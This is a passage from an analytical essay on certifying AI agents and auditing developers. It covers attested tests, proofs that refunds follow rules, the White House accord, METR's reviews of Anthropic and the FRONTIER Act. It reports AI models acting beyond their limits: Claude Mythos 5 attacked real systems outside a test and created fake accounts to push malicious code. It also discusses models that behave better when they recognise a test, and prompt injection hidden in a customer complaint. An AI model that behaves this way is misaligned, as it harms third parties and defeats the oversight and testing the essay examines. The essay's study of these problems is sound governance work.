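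Rerunning the model takes much less computation than a proof but is less exact, because the same model can answer the same question differently. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* compared nine models and found that the most variable was 5.8 times as variable as the least. The checker therefore has to allow some differences, and a cheap model that imitates the certified one well might pass.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties don't trust hardware, and trusted execution environments where they do. The refund agent handles a constant stream of small payments, so using a trusted execution environment with an occasional full zero-knowledge proof seems sensible.

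### Tools, instructions and permissions

A model's fingerprint stays the same when the agent gets a new tool, so *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* uses a separate fingerprint for the tool list. Proof of what program ran isn't enough either, even in a scheme like BAID that ties an agent's identity to its exact program. Agents can pick up tools while they run, for instance through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to other software. A refund agent could gain the power to change customers' bank details, and its program and model would both still match their fingerprints.

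The proposed certificate therefore names the model, the tools and the agent's permissions. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second can't have more permissions than the first. In the simplest version, checking a certificate takes about a ten-thousandth of a second, so a payment system could check one before every refund.

Somebody still has to compute the tools' current fingerprint. If the seller's own software does it, a dishonest seller could keep sending the old fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint inside a trusted execution environment would prevent that, so the two methods work better together.

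Instructions are harder to cover, because the fingerprint doesn't change with the conversation. If the retailer told its agent to be generous with loyal customers, the instruction would presumably count as part of the conversation, so the certificate would stay valid. It would also stay valid if a fraudster hid instructions in a complaint. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes a tamper-evident record that would help investigators trace such an attack after the money was lost.

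*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system meant to prove which model and which hidden instructions from the seller produced a reply, without revealing either. It is also meant to work with the ordinary software that sellers use to run models. This would let the retailer confirm that the agent has the same hidden instructions as the one the certifier tested, but it wouldn't help the retailer predict the effect of a sentence it added itself.

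### Proving that an action follows a rule

A test samples an agent's behaviour. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent instead prove, before it acts, that the action meets a stated rule. The method turns the rule into a formula that equals zero exactly when the rule holds. For example, "these two numbers are equal" becomes the square of their difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

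Suppose the retailer's rule is that a refund must equal the price paid, and must either be at most $50 or have a manager's approval. Let $a$ be the refund and $p$ the price. Let $c$ be 0 if the refund is at most $50 and 1 if it is more, and let $m$ be 1 if a manager approved it and 0 if not. The formula is

$$V = (a-p)^2 + c\,(m-1)^2.$$

A $40 refund on a $40 order gives $V=0$, so it may go ahead. An unapproved $80 refund on an $80 order gives $V=1$. An $80 refund on a $60 order gives $V=400$ even if a manager approved it. The agent, or software working alongside it, would attach a short proof that $V=0$, and the payment company would refuse to pay without one.

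Rules like this have an advantage over tests because they apply to every action. A fraudster who found a phrase that fooled the agent still couldn't make it pay $80 without approval, so the retailer wouldn't need to estimate how often the agent gets fooled.

Gabbay says that such a proof doesn't show that the rule is right. The retailer's rule has no limit per customer, so a thief could collect 100 refunds of $40, each with a valid proof. The proof also doesn't show that the facts put into the formula are true. If the agent took the price from a forged receipt, the formula would still give zero. Nobody can write a formula for whether a customer is lying about a damaged parcel.

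For a rule this simple, the retailer may not need cryptography. If its payment system has access to the order and the approval, it can check the rule directly. Proofs become useful when the checker shouldn't see the data, for example when an outside payment company has to enforce the rule without access to the retailer's customer records.

### Secret models and secret questions

Attested tests are useful even though they, like all certificates, can't prove safety. Most certificates also depend on the seller's honesty about what the certifier examined. An attested test, combined with a fingerprint check whenever the agent runs, removes that dependence, so a software version of PIP's fraud would no longer work.

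A trusted execution environment also makes better tests possible, because it lets the certifier keep its questions secret from the seller and the seller keep its model secret from the certifier. If a certifier publishes its questions, sellers can train their models to answer them. If it doesn't publish them, it normally has to either send them to the seller's computers, where the seller can read them, or ask for a copy of the model, which few sellers would hand over.

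This is particularly useful when there are several certifiers. Three of them could each test a model with their own secret questions, and the retailer could confirm from the fingerprints that all three had tested the same one. Because the certifiers couldn't copy one another's questions, they would be less likely to miss the same problems. An accreditation body could also have an independent laboratory repeat a certifier's test on exactly the same model without asking the seller for the weights, which would make the repeat more exact than Gujarat's repeat measurements could be.

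If the questions are secret, buyers and rival certifiers can't judge whether they are any good. A certifier could write 500 easy questions, keep them secret and issue properly signed results for years. Somebody independent has to read the questions, which is why Schnabl and colleagues have the certifier agree on the test with a regulator first. Certifiers could also publish old questions after replacing them, so that outsiders could at least judge last year's test.

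### Whom the retailer still has to trust

The first party the retailer has to trust is the chip maker, because anyone with its signing keys could produce false results that looked genuine. Researchers showed in 2025 that people with physical access to a server could defeat some of these protections, and Nvidia's documentation for its protected GPUs puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" out of scope, as noze reports. The seller therefore shouldn't have custody of the machine that tests its agent. In the prototype, Amazon supplied both the protected hardware and the servers, so the retailer would have had to trust Amazon in both roles.

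When someone discovers a weakness, buyers' software can stop accepting signatures from the affected version, but earlier results from that version also become doubtful. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers. A forger would then have to defeat all of them to fool a retailer that insisted on every signature. But the seller would take a bigger risk, because a flaw in any one chip could expose its model. With zero-knowledge proofs, the retailer doesn't have to trust chip makers, but it does have to trust the people who wrote and checked the proof software.

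The second is the test's author. The hardware runs whatever program the author supplies, including any mistakes in it. In the prototype's toxicity test, the model sometimes refused to reply, which counts as harmless. If a refund test treated silence the same way, an agent that ignored every customer would get a perfect score with a valid signature.

The third is whoever publishes the list of approved fingerprints. A fingerprint is a meaningless string of characters until somebody states that it belongs to version 3.2 of the refund agent, or to a test program that an expert has reviewed. If the seller controls the list, it can add the fingerprint of a cheaper model, and the retailer's software will accept it without warning. A certifier or scheme owner should keep the list instead, in a public log where other certifiers can see each new entry and ask which test that version passed.

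## The White House accord: AI developers choose their outside auditors

A hardware signature that proves which model took a test can't show the retailer how well the model's developer controls what it builds. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six large companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which each company is to have an external auditor check those controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed run on models from those three. The accord therefore probably covers the model inside the refund agent, though not the company that sells the agent.

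### What the companies promised

The other signatories were Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (the later commitments name SpaceX instead). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, to set up four layers of control:

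1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
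4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This division of labour is sensible, and large banks use a similar one. Managers who run the controls can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them, and a board committee makes that harder.

But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The government's Super Intelligence Force follows up on the promises but has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The task force can embarrass a company that breaks its promises but has no power to fine it.

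The accord originally had no dates, but the six companies agreed some with the task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

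The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. Each company also writes its own standards, so it chooses both the auditor and what the auditor measures it against. A company with low standards could pass easily while a more ambitious competitor failed. The accord sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for completing an audit, so a company that signed a contract on 31 December and received its first audit report in 2028 would have kept its promise.

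### What counts as an independent audit

Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. In Desai's example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and writes a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system and may not know that the evaluator helped design the controls.

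Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and an independent check on the quality of their work. Schellman sells such audits and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the objection is still a good one. Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms, the obvious candidates, are qualified for the whole job. Technical evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour, while assurance firms have more experience with governance and records.

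Requiring auditors to be qualified wouldn't solve the problem of developers choosing their own auditors, as Gujarat's certified audit firms showed. The December commitments don't rule out certifier shopping or require developers to name the firms they approached but didn't hire. Assigning auditors centrally would prevent certifier shopping, but the companies haven't agreed to it.

The audit's scope matters most to the retailer. The auditor checks whether the developer's controls work, and the dangers the accord lists are mostly catastrophic. They don't include an agent paying out on a forged receipt. The retailer would therefore learn little about its own agent's exposure to refund fraud from even an excellent audit of OpenAI or Anthropic.

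### What METR learned about Anthropic

Anthropic has already allowed outside assessments of its models. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face hack, published three in autumn 2026, on different terms.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the most useful review for judging the accord. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. It argues that the models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if the models did misbehave.

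The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of this report. They ran no tests and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

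A verdict of this kind doesn't last long, because the main reason for calling the risk low gets weaker if the next model is more capable and everything else stays the same. The review covered Anthropic's models as of July but came out on 20 October, after METR had published an assessment of a newer model. The refund agent could get a similar verdict, because an agent that can pay at most $50 is fairly safe even if it is easy to fool. If the certificate read only "low risk", the retailer would have no warning against raising the limit to $500.

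Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would overestimate the monitoring, and even those who also read the review couldn't tell by how much.

The terms of METR's three assessments differed a good deal.

| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
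|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mostly Anthropic's own benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview, plus a few tests over 10 working days | Could review and edit |
| 20 October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal report | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| 5 November, on AI that speeds up AI research | The private report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |

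For the first of these, METR worked unpaid, drafted the summary, and approved the text after Anthropic had a chance to edit it (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this at the top of the page, which is more disclosure than most certifiers provide.

METR saw much more in its November work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A threshold is useful only if someone notices when a model crosses it, so it helps to have an outsider who can dispute the developer's assessment.

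But the public could check less of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is a decent compromise, because readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

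*Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) describes a trade-off between access and credibility across hundreds of assessment methods. Insiders see the most but have the least credibility with the public, and the reverse is true of hostile outsiders. METR's autumn work fits this pattern fairly well, since the public saw less of its evidence as its access to the company deepened.

Grading each audit by how much the auditor had to take on trust could make these differences visible. The lowest grade would go to an audit that lasts a fixed time and depends mostly on what the developer hands over. A middle grade would go to an audit in which the auditor chooses which systems, records and staff to examine. The highest would require continuous checking, perhaps using attested records of what ran on the developer's computers, that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive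 the auditor. The October review would be near the bottom, through no fault of the reviewers, and so would TÜV Rheinland's announced visits to PIP.

Anthropic has since moved up the scale. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their October review before these terms existed.

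Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing set in August while gathering material to share with METR, before METR had asked any hard questions about it. The set contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

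### Models that notice the test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran into a problem that affects every certificate based on testing. In the summer of 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one of those nine runs, it created fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into accepting malicious code.

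In October the institute reported that when it replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between the institute and Anthropic about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

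A certifier needs to know whether the better results came from training or from the models detecting a test. Improvements from training should carry over to real use, but good behavior that depends on detecting a test may not carry over at all. PIP's inspectors had much the same problem on their announced visits.

Suppose a newer model made no attack in 43 runs but stated in 30 of them that it was being tested. A cautious certifier would rely only on the other 13. The 95% upper limit on the attack rate is about 7% with 43 clean runs but about 21% with 13, the same rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaved in the original test. The clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the newer model was any better.

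More generally, if a model recognises a share $d$ of the tests and always behaves well in those, then $n$ clean tests support an upper limit on its real failure rate $f$ of roughly

$$f \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-d)}.$$

For a refund agent that passed 5,000 independent tests, the limit on $f$ is 0.06% if it recognises none of them, 0.6% if it recognises 90%, and 6% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on $f$. The certifier doesn't know $d$ either. Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a rough idea of $d$, because a model can react to the signs of a test without mentioning them. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* is that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

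Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test, or seem to. In Anthropic's own four incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that treats the real world as an exercise may attack more freely. Test results may therefore differ from behaviour in use, but a certifier can't assume they are always too favourable.

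Extra certifiers don't help much here, because three of them could use different secret questions but all send requests that look like tests, and so miss the same failures. It would help more to make the tests resemble ordinary work. With the retailer's consent, a certifier could slip forged receipts in among real complaints on the live system and stop any payment at the last step. It could also examine records of what the agent did with real customers. Neither method works well for the rare catastrophic actions that the accord is mainly about, because nobody would stage a realistic one on a live system and ordinary records may contain none.

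### The dispute over METR's independence

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that, as the companies looked for auditors, some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about catastrophe from AI.

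Some of the ties are personal. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack, which involved OpenAI's models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished. Others in the field told Curi that it has always been small, and that former employees of the developers are well suited to evaluating models.

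Those replies answer some of the criticism. The date of Christiano's appointment matters less if the investigator could have anticipated it, which METR's statement doesn't settle. The point about expertise is true but applies in every industry. Accountants also learn the trade alongside the people they later audit, and their profession responded with rules on who must step aside.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this comparison and answers the title's question with "No." METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant's rules would probably oblige METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Amodei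 had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

The last of these points seems to me the hardest to answer, and it has little to do with anybody's friends or beliefs.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to the developer's models and records. The developer can withdraw that access, which gives it influence over the evaluator much as a fee would. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood, an AI safety research group, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to Redwood, because it doesn't depend on them much. Losing them would do more harm to a group whose main work is assessing developers from the inside.

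Working with several developers reduces this dependence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. If one company had dropped out, METR would still have had three, and the public could have drawn its own conclusions about the one that left. Having a single evaluator look at all four companies also makes them easier to compare, while six separately chosen auditors may not.

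METR's published findings are some evidence in its favour. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would probably not have called the company's risk report far from adequate, or disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. But outsiders can't see the findings METR decided not to pursue, so this doesn't prove that it never softens anything.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a better test than counting social ties. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement. By this standard, METR's November assessment did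 less well than its report on the Hugging Face hack, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right word for work on whether people could lose control of AI. An auditor compares a claim with the facts, but developers' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure it. Cotra wants outside groups to investigate open questions and produce new evidence, as scientists do. If Cotra is right, an auditor hired under the accord could confirm that a company ran its monitoring as planned, but not that the monitoring would catch a model trying to evade it. Refund fraud is easier to audit because people can count the money.

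### A standards body run by the industry

The companies could solve some of these problems by agreeing on one set of tests and one list of evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body in September 2026 that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body similar to FINRA, the industry-funded supervisor of stockbrokers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

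The Frontier Model Forum already gives the industry a place for this kind of cooperation. Its report on outside assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes them as a complement to developers' internal assessments, for use "where appropriate". Developers would presumably decide when outside assessments were appropriate. A new body would improve on this only if its tests were compulsory for members and it, rather than the developer, picked the tester.

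A common standard would end certifier shopping, but its mistakes would affect everyone, as a single certifier's would. The companies that have to pass the tests would also have a large say in writing them, and they might find it hard to agree. A White House official told Curi that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything".

Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models instead. Rivals have the expertise, and unlike the accreditation bodies that evaluate one another, they could benefit from finding a competitor's faults. That might make them harsh reviewers, or it might lead them to agree not to fail each other's models. A developer would also have to show its unreleased models to its main competitors, and some of the people Curi reports on think the idea is unlikely for that reason.

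However the auditors are chosen, someone has to act on their findings. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Miranda Bogen, who runs the center's AI governance lab, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs standards of measurement, ways to report failed checks to the right outsiders, a duty to fix the faults, and a clear division of responsibilities.

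The accord does best on the last of these, since its four layers make it fairly clear who does what. It also makes the board committee responsible for seeing that faults get fixed, although no law enforces this. OpenAI is backing a House bill that would make outside evaluators compulsory. The accord has no common measurements yet. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, so if an auditor finds in February that a developer's monitoring is failing, the retailer and the company that built the refund agent on that developer's model may never find out.

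## The FRONTIER Act: verifiers licensed by the government

The White House accord lets each developer hire any auditor it likes. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require the biggest developers to be checked by an outside firm licensed by the government. It covers only companies that train the largest AI models. The refund agent probably runs on a model from one of those companies, but the bill would not require anyone to examine the agent itself or the company that sells it.

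Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor the bill. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September the chair of the main committee, Brett Guthrie, declined to set a date for a vote and suggested it might not come until 2027 (Mark, *No AI regulation until next year*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, three other House members announced an outline for another bipartisan safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

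This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. The FRONTIER Act will therefore almost certainly need reintroducing, and the details of the July text may change.

### Which developers the bill covers

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties listed for the tiers above it in the table. The financial figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

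| Developer | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

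A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies from a gradual expansion of the rules, but AI development keeps getting cheaper. If a company could build an equally dangerous model for $5 billion in a few years, it would never need an IVO.

The bill is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Refund fraud is on a different scale, since it would take 20 million refunds of $50 to lose $1 billion.

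### Following a framework, and having a good one

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. If the framework promises to test the developer's models for hacking ability once a year, the yearly audit would check whether the developer ran the test, while the IVO would judge whether once a year is often enough.

Every large frontier developer must have the audit. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts on the safety of frontier models, but it doesn't need a licence. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial stake in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, although the developer can make it read sensitive material on site and restrict note-taking. Its report describes any material departures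 from the framework and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An audit like this gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer that promised weekly tests but ran them every ten days would have to explain the departure, while one that promised a yearly test and ran it would not. The accord has the same weakness. The bill reduces the problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and, for the very large developers, by adding the IVO.

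The IVO has to decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. This cost-benefit test allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

It is also very hard to apply. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $500 billion but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of disaster at 1% would estimate the expected loss at $100 billion and approve the safeguards. One that puts it at 10% would estimate $1 trillion and reject them. Both could be honest and competent, since there is no settled way to measure such probabilities. Choosing among credit raters mattered most for the assets that were hardest to value, and a developer choosing an IVO would be in a similar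 position.

The assessment must also cover models that the developer uses only internally. This improves on a product certificate, because an AI system could do serious damage inside the company that built it before any customer sees it.

### Getting a licence

An accreditation body usually checks certifiers against a common standard. An applicant for an IVO licence would instead propose its own methods, subject to minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. Its plan would have to cover:

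- the benchmarks, measurements and technologies it will use to judge a developer's safeguards;
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer takes it;
- how its methods will keep up with changes in AI;
- any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the assessing.

The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant has shown it is independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, could advise on granting and revoking licences.

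The bill leaves the definition of independence from the industry to regulations, which must require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The argument over METR's independence shows how much the definition matters. A rule that excluded anyone who had recently worked for a developer, or was married to someone who had, might rule out many of the people who know how to do the work, while a looser rule might let in a firm that earned most of its income from consulting for AI companies.

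Every IVO would also earn fees from the industry it is supposed to be independent of, because the developer hires it. Oddly, the bill explicitly bans fees that depend on the result only for the unlicensed yearly auditors. For IVOs, it leaves the matter to the regulations on conflicts of interest. Those regulations should contain the same ban, but putting it in the law would be safer.

### Losing it

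The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that its plan was materially misleading, that the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, that it has lost its independence or broken its statutory duties, or that new technology has made its methods obsolete. The last ground is unusual and sensible. Under it, an IVO that follows its approved plan could still lose its licence because models can detect its tests.

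An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to have acceptable safeguards. To keep the licence, it must show that it had reported the fault and recommended adequate repairs, and that the problem arose because the developer didn't make them, not because its own work was deficient. This is a stronger sanction than most certifiers face. After the DigiNotar break-in, outsiders couldn't tell whether the audit was at fault, whereas the bill would require the IVO to prove that its work wasn't the cause.

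A near miss or a second assessment could also show that the safeguards were inadequate, before a disaster happens. But the rule gives IVOs a reason to report every conceivable fault. An IVO that recommended 200 changes would be more likely to have one it could point to after a failure, but the developer and the government would struggle to tell which changes mattered. Requiring IVOs to rank the faults by seriousness would help.

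Revoking a licence could also be hard in practice. If only two IVOs were licensed and one lost its licence, the other might not have enough staff to take on the extra clients. The bill sets no deadline for a developer whose IVO has lost its licence to find a replacement. Browser makers had the same difficulty with certificate authorities that were too large to remove.

### One report from start to finish

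An IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. For example, it might submit a report on 1 March in which it finds weak monitoring of a developer's internal AI agents.

1. On 1 March, the report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It describes the methods, any limits on access, the faults and the recommended repairs. A senior official of the IVO signs it and certifies that it omits nothing material.
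2. By 15 March, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within seven days of getting that answer, so by 22 March at the latest, the IVO gives its opinion on whether the developer's actions are adequate.
4. By 31 March, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

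If the IVO later learns something that makes its earlier conclusion wrong, it has seven days to submit a supplementary report. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to give an opinion.

If the IVO concludes that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

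Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is one of the best features of the bill. Anthropic could review and edit METR's September assessment of its new model before publication. Under the bill, a developer could still argue with the IVO over a draft, but it couldn't change a finished report before the government saw it. Redactions would also be harder to abuse, because the Under Secretary could read the full report and review a redaction that looked too broad, and the published copy would have to include reasons for what was left out.

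If the IVO finds the safeguards inadequate but the danger isn't imminent, the developer must describe what it intends to do, and the IVO may find that plan inadequate too. The July text doesn't directly require the developer to make the repairs, or to hold back a model until it has. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The published summary and the attention of state attorneys general might persuade most developers to make the repairs, but the value of the assessment depends a good deal on those rules, which have not been written.

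### A market of verifiers, but one for each developer

The bill assumes that several IVOs will compete. It requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are of the industry and what keeps others out.

However, each developer needs only one IVO, which it chooses itself. The bill doesn't require a developer to name the IVOs it approached and rejected, whereas the EU's AI Act in effect does for simultaneous applications. The bill also doesn't limit how long an IVO may serve the same client.

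A developer couldn't hire three IVOs and hide the two worst reports, because every report goes to the government. This prevents the simplest form of certifier shopping, but IVOs would still have a reason to cater to developers, because a developer could read the track records of five IVOs and hire the one that had found the fewest faults.

The government's one way to get a second opinion is through the Under Secretary, who may order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, check repairs, or follow up after a serious incident. This is the closest thing in the bill to Gujarat's repeat measurements, but it happens only if the Under Secretary orders it. The bill doesn't require that a different IVO do the new assessment or that the government choose the IVO. An IVO that repeated its own assessment would probably miss the same things.

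A better rule would have the Under Secretary pick a share of reports at random and assign each to a second IVO. If the share were 20%, as in Gujarat, an IVO that submitted two reports a year would have a 26% chance of escaping any repeat over three years:

$$0.8^{6} \approx 26\%.$$

The second IVO might still hesitate to embarrass a developer it hoped to win as a client, a conflict that Gujarat's engineering colleges did not have. The UK's AI Security Institute or an American equivalent could play the colleges' role for part of the work.

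### Would revocation keep an IVO honest?

Suppose an IVO has $n$ clients of equal value. A strict report raises the chance of losing the client by $\ell$, and a soft one raises the chance of losing the licence by $q$. Losing a client costs the IVO $1/n$ of its future profits, while losing the licence costs all of them. A soft report therefore pays when

$$q < \frac{\ell}{n}.$$

Suppose there are six very large developers, and a strict report makes a developer 50 percentage points more likely to leave its IVO. If two IVOs have three clients each, the threat of revocation deters a soft report only if the report raises the chance of revocation by at least 17 points. The threshold rises to 50 points if six IVOs have one client each.

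So the competitive market that the GAO is supposed to encourage could weaken the bill's main sanction. The problem is worse than in credit ratings, where a few banks already had a lot of influence, because IVOs have only a handful of possible clients. Requiring a developer to get the Under Secretary's permission before changing IVO would reduce $\ell$, and so would fixed terms of several years. Random assignment would reduce it further, because a developer couldn't choose its next IVO either.

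Lawsuits would put very little pressure on IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune, under federal and state law, from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had acted consistently with its duties and the regulations could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

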